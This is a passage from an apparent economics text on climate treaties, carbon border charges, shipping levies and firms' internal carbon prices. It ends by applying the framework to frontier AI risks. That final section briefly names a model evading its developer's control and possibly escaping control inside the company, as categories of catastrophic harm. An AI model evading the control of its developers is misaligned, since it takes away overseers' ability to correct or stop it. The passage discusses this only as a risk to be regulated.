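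Suppose each of the ten countries has one such plant. If all of them run clean, each country gives up 30 and avoids 80 of harm, a gain of 50. But whatever the other nine do, a country gains 22 by letting its own plant run dirty, because it saves 30 and suffers only 8 more harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) classes overfishing of migratory tuna, damage to the ozone layer and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas too, at least in their simplest forms.

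Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated that if every country set a carbon price equal to the harm its emissions do at home, the average price would be roughly a tenth of the harm to the world. The ratio is similar for the ten equal countries (8 out of 80). Actual prices are even lower. Averaged over all emissions, including the 71 percent with no direct price, the World Bank's figure of $21 a tonne falls to about $6, or 3 percent of the $190 in global harm.

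### Treaties that police themselves

The ten countries could sign a treaty, as countries often do. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, put the number of international environmental agreements at more than 140 by 1991, excluding those between only two countries. But no court or police force can make a country join a treaty or stop it from leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties would survive if each member stayed only as long as it was better off staying than leaving.

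A simplified version of his argument uses the ten plants. The treaty's members clean up if that benefits them as a group, and the other plants run dirty. Gains are measured against the case where no plant cleans up.

| Countries in the treaty | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (would not clean up) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 200 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 250 |
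| 10 | 50 | none outside | 500 |

Each member of the ten-country treaty gets 50, but a country that left while the others carried on would get 72 (nine clean plants worth 8 each, and no cost). Countries therefore leave until only four remain. If one of those four left, the other three would each be paying 30 for a benefit of 24, so they would give up, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. The four-member treaty achieves a total net benefit of 200 out of a possible 500.

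A treaty can keep all ten members if it requires very little. Suppose a minor adjustment to each plant costs 10 and prevents 11 of harm, or 1.1 in each country. With ten members, each gains 1. If one leaves, the other nine would each pay 10 for 9.9 of benefit, so they stop, and the country that left loses its gain of 1. Everyone therefore signs, and the world gains 10. Barrett found the same pattern in a richer model where countries choose how much to cut. In that model, many countries stay in only when full cooperation would gain little more than no cooperation.

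Countries deal with each other repeatedly, so they might threaten to punish a cheat later. Barrett's other model allows this but requires the threat to be believable. If one of the ten countries goes back to the dirty process, the others could all do the same in revenge. But each of them would then lose the 42 it gets from nine clean plants, so they would prefer to forgive the cheating once it had happened. The cheat can foresee this, so the threat would not deter it. Barrett concluded from both models that when many countries share a resource, treaties do little to improve on countries acting alone.

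Among other things, the model leaves out that some governments care about foreigners or about their reputation, and that countries can pay each other to join. Still, climate agreements have roughly fit the model. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. Almost every country joined the Paris agreement of 2015, which lets each one choose its own target, and the United States has left it twice. In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), Nordhaus blames the voluntary design of both agreements, which he says encourages free-riding.

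### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of governments cooperating to correct a harm that crosses borders. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Every country eventually joined, later amendments turned the limits into bans, and the world has now stopped making nearly all of the chemicals the original treaty covered.

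One reason is that cutting CFCs cost little compared with the harm it prevented. Before ratification, EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the estimated benefit to the United States was about $1.4 trillion. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the law professor Cass Sunstein, compares these figures with an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. In the ten-country example, a clean process that cost 5 instead of 30 would be worth adopting without a treaty, because it would prevent 8 of harm at home.

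So the United States needed little persuading. Others might have stayed out and made cheap CFCs for export, so the protocol banned trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later trade in some products that contained them. Suppose staying out is worth 22 to a country, but each member's trade limits cost an outsider 3. An outsider that faces seven members loses 21 and stays out, while one that faces eight loses 24 and does better to join. Once all ten countries are in, one that left would lose 27 to save 22. A treaty of this kind therefore needs enough members at the start. The protocol came into force only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' switching costs.

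It helped that only a few chemical companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, although the treaty then required only a cut by half. Yet DuPont went on releasing PFOA into the Ohio River. With CFCs, it could expect its competitors to face limits too, and it was developing substitutes to sell. Its behaviour in the two cases is more consistent with pursuing profit than with a change of heart.

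Climate change lacks most of these advantages. Almost every firm burns fossil fuels or buys from one that does, so a ban on trade in goods made with them would cover almost all trade. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in whatever way suits it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did something like this in 2016, when they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and are powerful greenhouse gases.

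### A club with a tariff

Nordhaus thought a small penalty on all trade could get countries to cut emissions where a ban could not. Members of his proposed climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price, and each would keep the revenue it collected at home. They would also charge a single low tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing those goods caused emissions.

He tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club cut pollution by more than a minimal amount. With a target price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of around 2 percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. The tariff works like the penalty of 3 in the example, since a country outside a large club loses more in trade than it saves by polluting. It is also more credible than the threat to pollute in revenge, because a country that imposes a small tariff usually gains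 a little from it.

The club gets harder to hold together as the carbon price rises, because joining costs more. At $100 a tonne, modest tariffs no longer make up for that cost. When Nordhaus wrote, $25 was close to his estimate of the social cost of carbon. If the later US estimate of $190 is nearer the truth, the model's stable $25 club would charge about an eighth of the right price. That would be much better than $6, but it would leave much of the harm uncorrected.

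Nordhaus also assumed in his model that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, and he recognised that trade law would have to change to allow the penalty. No government has set up such a club.

### Europe's charge on imports

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers only aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen and fertilisers (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). EU producers of these goods already need allowances for their emissions. Importers must now buy certificates for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emitted, at the average price of EU allowances. That price was €75.36 a tonne for the first quarter (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 for the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

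When harms cross borders, the main aim is to prevent leakage, the part of a reduction in harm that is cancelled because the activity moves to another country or firm. If a carbon price closes a European steelworks and customers buy from an equally dirty one abroad, Europe loses jobs without reducing global emissions.

Importers do not pay the full carbon price on every tonne of emissions. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an EU steelmaker would still get free allowances for 1.2 of them. The importer then needs certificates for the other 0.8, which cost about €66 at the third-quarter price. If the foreign steelmaker has already paid €20 in carbon charges at home, the importer owes about €46. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the November regulation on deducting these foreign charges. The regulation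 recognises carbon markets in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries, but importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free allowances and refunds.

The deduction for carbon prices paid at home is the part of the border charge most like a club. A government whose firms sell steel to Europe can let the EU collect the €66, or charge some of it itself and keep the money. This gives a country like Turkey, which sells a lot to Europe, quite a good reason to introduce a carbon price. But the pressure applies only to the carbon in goods that reach the EU. A country that burns coal to heat its own homes pays nothing for those emissions, and a steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Charges on the carbon content of imports are therefore a weak incentive to join a club, and Nordhaus rejected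 them for that purpose, though they are a sensible defence against leakage.

Importers cannot buy certificates until 1 February 2027, and the first, for 2026 imports, are due by 30 September that year (Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The charge may fall before it rises, because in July 2026 the Commission proposed giving European industry more free allowances, and each extra free allowance for a European producer reduces what importers of the same product owe. The campaign group Sandbag, which wants a stricter system, objects that this proposal and a similar one in the European Parliament would make the system less ambitious (Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*). Britain plans its own import charge for 2027, with illustrative rates for steel and other goods much lower than the EU's (Silva (2026), in *UK unveils indicative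 CBAM calculation values for 2027*).

### The shipping charge

International shipping produces about 3 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, mostly outside any country's territory. It seemed well suited to the kind of separate agreement Barrett recommended. The UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO) already writes the industry's pollution rules, and the countries that accept them register 97 percent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, according to IMO (2025). Free-riding is also harder at sea than on land, because ships have to call at ports, where inspectors can enforce the rules even on ships registered in countries that never signed.

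In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve a charge on shipping emissions. Under the plan, described in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025), large ships would have to cut their emissions per unit of energy. The easier of two targets would rise from a 4 percent cut in 2028 to 30 percent in 2035, and the harder one from 17 to 43 percent. Ships would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the limit set by the easier target and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits.

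A ship would pay far less per tonne on average than the headline price. If it burned ordinary fuel in 2028 and emitted 100 tonnes, it would pay $380 a tonne on 4 of them and $100 a tonne on 13, a total of $2,820, or about $28 a tonne. At the 2035 targets and the same prices, the average would be $127 a tonne. Researchers at University College London expected the charge to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, but to bring emissions only 10 percent below their 2008 level by 2030. The IMO's strategy calls for at least 20 percent. Pacific island states, which had wanted a flat levy on every tonne, abstained.

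Even that compromise was not adopted. The United States had walked out of the April talks. In August four members of the Trump cabinet called the plan a global carbon tax and said they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other IMO members failed to support them, in the Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). The administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that backed the charge, gCaptain reported. In October the IMO's members met to adopt the plan but voted 57 to 49 to delay the decision for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025).

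They did not adopt it in 2026 either. The committee's meeting ended on 4 December without a vote on the charge, and the members agreed on the outline of a different text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new text would begin with one target instead of two and leaves the numbers open. A shipowner who missed the target could invest in a clean shipping project instead of paying into a common fund, and might earn a return on the investment. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries still supported the basic design of the old plan, including the two targets and the fund. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio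 Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Talks resume in April.

A powerful opponent threatened to punish countries that joined, which is the reverse of Nordhaus's club. Barrett's model doesn't quite describe this, because countries were not leaving one by one to enjoy the benefits for free. Trade penalties help whichever side has the larger market and is willing to use it, and in 2025 that was a government that opposed the charge.

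Unusually for a regulated industry, shipowners were readier for a carbon price than some governments were. Their main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, had supported a levy before the 2025 vote, though at $20 a tonne when Pacific islands wanted at least $150. In December 2026 it said it was disappointed by the delay and asked for a single global rule to replace regional carbon charges, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). This is partly self-interest, because an owner who pays the same as every competitor can pass most of the cost on to customers.

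Shipowners have done less without a rule. Container lines say they have invested $150 billion in ships designed to run on green fuels. These ships can generally burn ordinary fuel too, and biofuels made up only 1.2 percent of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025. Emissions per unit of transport work were 33 percent lower than in 2008, but burning less fuel also saves money. The industry seems to have paid for ships that can use green fuels and to be waiting for a rule before it pays for the fuels themselves.

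### Whether multinational firms can reach further

One attraction of relying on firms is that a company that owned all ten plants could order them all to run clean without a treaty. The border reduces the harm a government counts from 80 to 8, but it makes no difference to a shareholder who cares equally about strangers at home and abroad.

But a company with plants in ten countries can also move its polluting production to the one with the weakest rules. Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Exporting Pollution*, studied large listed companies that report their carbon dioxide emissions country by country to CDP, a non-profit. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies emitted less at home and more abroad, particularly in countries with weaker policies. Strict rules at home seemed to drive this shift more than lax rules abroad did. The effect was stronger in heavily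 polluting industries and in badly governed companies.

The same study found that these companies' total emissions fell when home policies tightened, so the extra pollution abroad cancelled only part of the reduction at home. If a company cuts 10 tonnes at home and adds 4 abroad, 40 percent of the cut has leaked, but its total emissions have still fallen by 6 tonnes. These multinationals did not carry their home standards abroad, but a government that regulates alone can still reduce their pollution overall.

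*Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) found worse leakage inside the United States by comparing plants before and after California began its carbon trading programme in 2013. Companies that were short of money moved production and emissions to similar, underused plants they owned in other states, and their total emissions did not fall. Companies with easier access to finance did not move production this way. Goods cross state lines without customs checks, so this is probably close to the worst case. The finding also suggests that firms under financial strain, which have the least to lose from lawsuits, are the most likely to escape a local rule.

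*Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that Europe's carbon market pushed emissions out of Europe in its early years. It used CDP data on the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014. Allowances were cheap for much of that period and heavy industry received most of its allowances free, so the companies had little reason to move, and the result may not hold at €80 a tonne.

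Companies' own standards have sometimes improved conditions abroad. In 1997 activists published a leaked audit of a Vietnamese factory that made shoes for Nike. It found that workers in parts of the plant were breathing a toxic solvent at up to 177 times the local legal limit. The next year Nike promised that all its shoe suppliers would meet American standards for indoor air. Dara O'Rourke, a researcher who had helped to expose the factory, went back in 1999 and found that it had replaced many of the solvents and improved its ventilation, though problems remained. Nike had enforced a limit that the Vietnamese government had not.

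A randomised trial in Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) supports the same point. It involved a group of international clothing companies that buy from Bangladesh, where the law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The buyers enforced this rule at a random subset of 84 supplier factories. Those factories complied more and became somewhat safer, without lower wages, employment or productivity. The gains came mostly from factories that were already well managed.

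In both cases the victims were identifiable, the companies' customers could be embarrassed by what happened to the victims, and the improvement was cheap. The buyers were also enforcing a local law, so they were helping a weak government more than replacing one. Carbon dioxide emissions have none of these features, and a buyer's threat to take its orders elsewhere has little effect on a plant that sells only in its own country.

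Companies that apply one strict standard worldwide do not seem to be worse off. American multinationals that applied a single stringent environmental standard everywhere had higher stock market values, relative to their assets, than those that followed weaker local rules (Dowell, Hart and Yeung 2000). But profitable companies may be better able to afford high standards, so this doesn't show that the standard raised their value.

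Some of what looks like voluntary restraint by companies is the effect of another country's law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls this the Brussels effect: when a product has to meet EU rules to be sold there, the maker often finds it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. This works for rules about what a product contains, such as lead in electronics, but not for factory pollution, because a company can make the same goods with a clean process in one country and a dirty one in another. An import charge like the EU's is meant to close that gap by charging for the emissions from making imported goods such as steel.

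### What would settle the question

Both sides of the argument about multinationals rely on data from companies that chose to report or to adopt a standard. A better study would follow every plant owned by many multinationals for about ten years, including the plants they sell, and measure pollution with satellites or independent monitors. Researchers could then compare what happens after a company adopts a worldwide standard with what happens after its home government tightens the law. They would also have to follow suppliers, because a company can meet its standard by closing a dirty plant and buying the same material from someone else's. Like leakage to a rival, this moves the pollution without reducing it.

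If plants in weakly regulated countries got cleaner after companies adopted such standards, and their suppliers and local competitors did not get dirtier, that would show that firms can reduce pollution where regulators cannot. If the improvement appeared only in products sold to countries with strict rules, or only where campaigners were watching, it would be mostly due to foreign law or bad publicity.

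The EU charge should test the other approach, because it covers steel and cement but leaves out many other energy-intensive goods. If governments abroad start charging their steelmakers a substantial carbon price, rather than setting one on paper to claim the deduction, that will show that a large market can make others act without a treaty. The first useful figures will come after September 2027. Researchers will need data from steelworks as well as customs, because if exporters only reroute their cleanest steel to Europe, emissions per tonne will fall in the customs data but not at the steelworks.

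## Firms that put their own price on harm

Europe's import charge makes a foreign steelmaker pay for its carbon. A company can also set an internal price on the harm it causes and use that price when making decisions. Most of the evidence on whether this reduces harm is about greenhouse gases.

Firms that price their own harm most often use a shadow price, a notional cost they add when comparing projects. Suppose the owners of the first plant have not built it yet and use a shadow price equal to the full harm. In their comparison, the dirty process earns 20 and the clean one 70, as under a tax, so they build the clean one. Unlike a tax, they never pay the shadow price to anyone. A shadow price used only for new projects does not affect plants that are already running.

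An internal fee affects existing plants because head office bills each department for the harm it does. If a plant would be billed 80 for its harm, and running it cleanly would reduce its profit by 30, a manager whose bonus depends on profit after the fee will run it cleanly. The fee only moves money within the company, but the switch reduces the company's profit by 30. The main difference from a tax is that head office can reduce the fee whenever it wants that profit back.

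A firm can also work out an implicit price from what it already spends. If the plant's harm of 80 comes from carbon dioxide valued at $190 a tonne, giving up 30 to avoid that harm implies a price of about $71 a tonne. This price describes a past decision and affects later ones only if the firm uses it as a shadow price or a fee.

A low internal price may not change what a firm does. At the first plant, the price has to exceed 37.5 percent of the true harm, which is also the threshold for a shareholder's concern for others in Hart and Zingales's model. At 37 percent, the dirty process is still more profitable after the internal charge, at 70.4 against 70 for the clean one. The firm could truthfully say that it prices its pollution even though the price had not affected its choice.

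### How many firms do it, and at what price

In 2024, 1,753 companies in 56 countries told the non-profit CDP that they used an internal carbon price, up from 927 in 2021, according to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025*. Among those that disclosed the type of price, almost two-thirds used a shadow price, 15 percent charged a fee and 13 percent used an implicit price. About a quarter of the companies set the price below $20 a tonne, and 15 percent set it above $130.

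The median internal carbon price is $49 a ton, according to WBCSD, a business association, up from the $25 that CDP reported for 2020. The $49 median is more than twice the $21 average that governments charge where they price carbon at all, but only about a quarter of the $190 social cost of carbon.

Some companies charge much more, at least on part of their emissions. The reinsurer Swiss Re charges its departments $134 a tonne for emissions from its operations and business travel, according to Trellis' *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees*. The payments company Klarna charges $200 a tonne for emissions from its operations and the energy it buys, but $10 for most of those from its suppliers, according to its head of climate in Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero's *Guidelines for setting a net zero-aligned internal carbon price* (2025). The table applies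 these prices to the first plant.

| Internal price | Per tonne | Share of $190 | Charge on the plant | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's fee on most emissions | $15 | 8% | 6 | Runs dirty |
| Median company | $49 | 26% | 21 | Runs dirty |
| Break-even | $71 | 37.5% | 30 | Either |
| Swiss Re's fee | $134 | 71% | 56 | Runs clean |
| Klarna's highest fee | $200 | 105% | 84 | Runs clean |

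Estimates of the social cost vary a lot. With the US government's 2021 figure of $51, the break-even price would be about $19, and the median company would run the plant clean. With a higher estimate of $390, which Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero also list, the break-even price would be about $146, higher than the price the great majority of companies use.

Firms with low emissions tend to set the highest internal carbon prices. Lyu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance*, studied 2,024 listed firms that reported to CDP between 2014 and 2021, of which 697 had adopted an internal carbon price. The average price was about $118 a tonne in health care but only $32 to $42 in energy, basic materials, technology and utilities. Fees, which involve real money, had a median of around $20, compared with $33 for shadow prices. The founder of the consultancy that compiled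 Trellis's data says firms with high profits relative to their emissions can afford higher fees. A software company could charge itself $200 a tonne with little effect on its profits, but a coal-heavy utility could not.

Some internal prices also reflect existing law. Lyu and colleagues note that Volkswagen's price of about $500 a tonne reflects EU penalties on the emissions of new cars, and that Ford's follows the price of EU allowances. Even where no law applies yet, a firm that expects a carbon tax has a financial reason to use a shadow price, because a dirty plant built today would be a bad investment once the tax arrived. Friedman's argument would allow this. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris agreement, American firms became less likely to have an internal price than similar firms elsewhere, which suggests many had been preparing for regulation. But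 Britain's 2019 net-zero law and Canada's carbon pricing for industry did not measurably increase the use of internal prices, so the link with policy is loose.

There is little evidence that shadow prices change many decisions. Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero report that development banks, which lend for projects in poorer countries, materially changed fewer than 5 percent of investment proposals because of them. They also report that large oil and gas companies have used shadow prices mostly to test how sensitive a project is to carbon costs, with little visible effect on where they invest. The three organizations recommend fees instead. Patch has an interest in that advice because it sells carbon credits, which companies often buy with the proceeds of a fee, but the calculation for the plant supports the same conclusion for any price at or below the median.

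### Microsoft's fee and its data centres

Microsoft has charged its departments for carbon since 2012. The fee is now $100 a tonne for business travel and $15 for everything else. The company has promised that by 2030 it will remove more carbon dioxide than it emits.

Microsoft's emissions, however, rose 25 percent, from 16.21 million tonnes in the 2024 fiscal year to 20.29 million in 2025, according to Facilities Dive (2026). They were already 23.4 percent above the 2020 level in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025). Microsoft mainly blames the construction of data centres for AI. Day (2026) notes in *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* that other technology companies have reported similar setbacks.

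Part of the jump comes from a change in what Microsoft buys. A wind farm can sell certificates that let the buyer count its own electricity as clean, even if the wind farm would have run anyway. After Microsoft paused these purchases, emissions from purchased electricity went from 2 to 13 percent of its reported total (S&P Global, 2026), which works out to more than half of the increase. Some of that is new demand, and some is pollution that the certificates had kept out of the total. Money from the fee had helped to buy environmental certificates since 2012, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025), so some of the earlier progress that the fee paid for may have been in reported emissions only.

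This does not prove that the fee has no effect. Microsoft's energy use rose 168 percent over the period in which its reported emissions rose 23.4 percent, and it has signed contracts for 34 gigawatts of carbon-free electricity, about half of which is still at the planning stage. Nobody knows what Microsoft would have emitted without the fee, and if the data centres are valuable enough, some would be worth building even at their full social cost. But a $15 charge on all 20.29 million tonnes comes to about $300 million, while the damage at $190 a tonne is about $3.9 billion. A fee that small probably did not decide how many data centres the company built or what powered them.

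### Yale's trial

The best experiment on internal prices was at Yale University, which tested a carbon charge in 20 buildings in 2015–16, including classrooms, laboratories, offices and student residences. Yale set the charge at the social cost of carbon, which official American estimates then put far below $190. According to Building Design+Construction, some buildings received regular statements of their energy use and what they would have owed, but no bill. Comparing these with the buildings that had money at stake helps separate the effect of the charge from the effect of the information.

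Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty published the results in *Nature* in 2017. Esty told the Yale Daily News that the results were strong and showed that "when people have to pay for a harm, they work to reduce it". Most of the changes were small. Some residences offered students prizes for saving energy by closing windows and adjusting radiators. Building managers found heating and cooling systems that ran when nobody was there, and others installed LED lights and motion sensors, according to the Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (2017).

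Yale was satisfied enough with the trial to extend its carbon charge in July 2017 to more than 250 buildings, which produce nearly 70 percent of the campus's carbon dioxide (Green Fiscal Policy Network, *Yale launches carbon charge for campus buildings and departments*, 2017).

The trial shows that a charge can get people to look for waste they had overlooked. Much of that waste was also costing Yale money in fuel, so a business might have found it without caring about the climate. The trial was small, covering twenty buildings, and one academic year is too short to show whether a charge changes what an organisation builds. Gillingham himself warned that people on a campus are excited to try new things. A university also has no competitors whose emissions rise when it cuts its own, as a firm might.

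### Companies that adopt a price

Studies of firms cover many more cases, but the firms choose whether to adopt an internal price. Suppose a firm decides to replace its old boilers, which will cut its emissions by 10 percent, and then announces an internal price as part of the same plan. A researcher who compares it with a firm that has done neither will wrongly attribute the 10 percent cut to the price. The danger is real. Lyu and colleagues found that firms with a science-based target, a public commitment to cut emissions in line with climate science, were about 14 percentage points more likely to have an internal price.

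They tried to reduce the problem by comparing adopters with other CDP reporters in the same country, industry and year, and by accounting for each firm's earlier emissions. Adopters' direct emissions grew more slowly over the next two years, by 22 to 25 percent of the average growth rate. Neither their total emissions nor their emissions per dollar of revenue were measurably lower. Adopters with higher internal prices emitted less per dollar of revenue in the following year but more in total.

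Adopters' return on assets was also about 0.05 percentage points lower, or roughly 3 percent of the average. American adopters moved investment away from their most profitable divisions, as one would expect if the price affected real decisions and the dirtiest divisions were the most profitable. But the level of the price made no difference to profits. If the price itself were driving these changes, a company charging $130 should give up more profit than one charging $10. Adoption may mostly be a sign that a firm was changing direction anyway.

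Lyu and colleagues summarise earlier results, which are mixed. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that American adopters emitted 13.5 percent less per employee and 15.7 percent less per dollar of revenue. Byrd and colleagues (2020), using data from 45 countries, found an effect on emissions per dollar only in capital-intensive industries with high emissions. *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* followed 57 firms from 2009 to 2021 and reports that total emissions fell by "2.677 times" after adoption. The sample is small, and the figure is hard to interpret because emissions can't fall by more than 100 percent.

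The evidence on compulsory prices is much better. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate from official data that the EU's carbon market led the manufacturers it covered to cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent. They detected no loss of output or employment, and no sign that the firms had outsourced their polluting production. The law determined who had to take part, which removes most of the concern about self-selection. So a price on carbon can change what firms do, but it is unclear whether firms will voluntarily set one high enough and keep it there.

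### When rivals replace the output

Even a real cut at one firm may not reduce total harm. Suppose the first plant makes 100 units a year and each causes 0.8 of harm. The table shows how total harm changes when the plant's owner accounts for that harm in different ways.

| What the firm does | Change in its own harm | Change in rivals' harm | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs clean and sells as much as before | −80 | 0 | −80 |
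| Halves output, and rivals make 40 of the lost 50 units the same way | −40 | +32 | −8 |
| Halves output, and rivals make 40 units with 1.2 of harm each | −40 | +48 | +8 |
| Sells the plant to a rival that runs it dirty | −80 | +80 | 0 |

The share of the cut that leaks away is

leakage = share of lost output that rivals replace × (rivals' harm per unit / the firm's harm per unit)

or 0.8 × 1 = 80 percent in the second row and 0.8 × 1.5 = 120 percent in the third. A firm that cleans up its process therefore does far more good than one that gives up business, unless the business it gives up is one that nobody else wants or could do as cheaply.

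The firm could report lower emissions in every row. Lyu and colleagues, like the studies they summarise, measured only each firm's own emissions, so even their modest result is an upper limit on the benefit if rivals took over any of the work. Firms in some industries often sell dirty assets, such as the old oil and gas wells that passed to weaker owners.

A law avoids most of this within its own borders, because it charges the rivals too.

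### Why firms would need to agree, and why they struggle to

Suppose competition has pushed prices down until the plant earns only 20 a year using the dirty process. The clean process costs 30 more, so a plant that switches alone loses 10 a year. It eventually closes, and its customers buy from the others. If ten such plants switched together and each charged 0.3 more per unit, each would still earn 20, provided customers kept buying as much. Customers would pay 300 more in total, and the neighbours would be spared 800 in harm.

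Each plant would gain 30 by cheating, so the ten would have to monitor each other. They would also be competitors agreeing to raise prices, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Suspicion is reasonable because plants that can agree on 0.3 can also agree on 0.5, and customers would then pay an extra 200 that funds no cleanup. Even an honest agreement leaves customers 300 worse off, and an authority that considers only customers will see no benefit unless they live downwind.

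The largest recent attempt at this kind of cooperation was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks set up in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. Members promised to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025)). The replacement problem is severe in banking because one lender's money is as good as another's. If a bank turns down a coal mine and a competitor lends on the same terms, the bank loses a customer and the mine still opens. The alliance could make a difference only if it included enough banks that refused borrowers had to pay more elsewhere, and a group that broad looks a lot like a boycott.

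Some US lawmakers alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke antitrust rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). Members began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada and beyond. In April 2025 the alliance gave its members more flexibility in how they set climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), but on 3 October it announced that the remaining members had voted to close it. Its guidance remains public, and individual banks can still follow it.

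Asset managers had a similar group, which suspended its work in January 2025 shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive (2025)). In October the group stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050.

Antitrust law hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, but officials became more likely to use it against climate agreements, and banks had more to lose by annoying them. It is impossible to say how much of the exodus was due to fear of lawsuits, to politics, or to relief at dropping a promise that had become expensive. Any of these would make a voluntary agreement fragile, because the banks lost almost nothing by leaving.

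A government could remove the legal part of the problem by approving particular agreements and checking that prices rose by no more than the cost of cleaning. But a government willing to do this could usually pass the rule itself, which would also bind firms that don't want to join. Approval is most useful where firms know more than the legislature, a problem AI companies raise when they discuss limiting themselves together.

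### Testing prices that no law requires

A large company could answer much of the question by repeating Yale's trial across its own factories. It would randomly assign sites to pay a fee, see only the figures or get neither, and it would test several fee levels, including some above $100. The trial would have to last at least five years, because the largest savings come when a site replaces its equipment. If sites paying $20 did no better than sites that only saw the figures, most internal prices in use today would have little effect beyond the company's accounts.

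Comparisons between companies will get easier. The IFRS sustainability standard, which applies to reporting periods from January 2024, requires companies to disclose whether and how they use an internal carbon price, and the price per tonne. Where countries make the standard compulsory, researchers will no longer depend on firms that volunteer their data to CDP. To measure the effect of a carbon price, they would still need cases where firms adopted one for reasons unrelated to their own plans, such as when a new owner imposes a price on every company it acquires.

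Any study of a firm's voluntary price has to include its rivals. A study of cement or steel could total the output and emissions of every plant in a regional market before and after the largest producer adopted a high fee, and track any plants it sold. If the market's total emissions fell by nearly as much as the producer's own, voluntary prices would deserve more credit than this section suggests.

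The American repeals also make it easier to judge firms' motives, because firms that used a shadow price only to prepare for federal limits now have much less reason to keep it. If companies that sell mainly in the United States still have internal prices of $100 or more in 2028, and still turn down projects because of them, it will be hard to explain that as anything but restraint.

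## How frontier AI risks fit each view

A company can put a price on its carbon emissions because economists have estimated the damage a tonne does. Frontier AI developers have no such estimate, because the worst harms people expect from their models are rare or have never happened, and a developer may not know everything its newest model can do.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists three kinds of harm: expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident of this kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A large cyberattack in which a person directs the model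 at every step seems to fall outside this definition.

Each harm poses different problems for the four views. Cyberattacks are frequent, so courts and insurers can learn from them, and much of the loss is financial. A biological attack could kill more people than any company could compensate for, and the attacker, rather than the developer, would directly cause the deaths. A model could escape its developer's control inside the company, before any customer had used it.

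### What a tax could charge for

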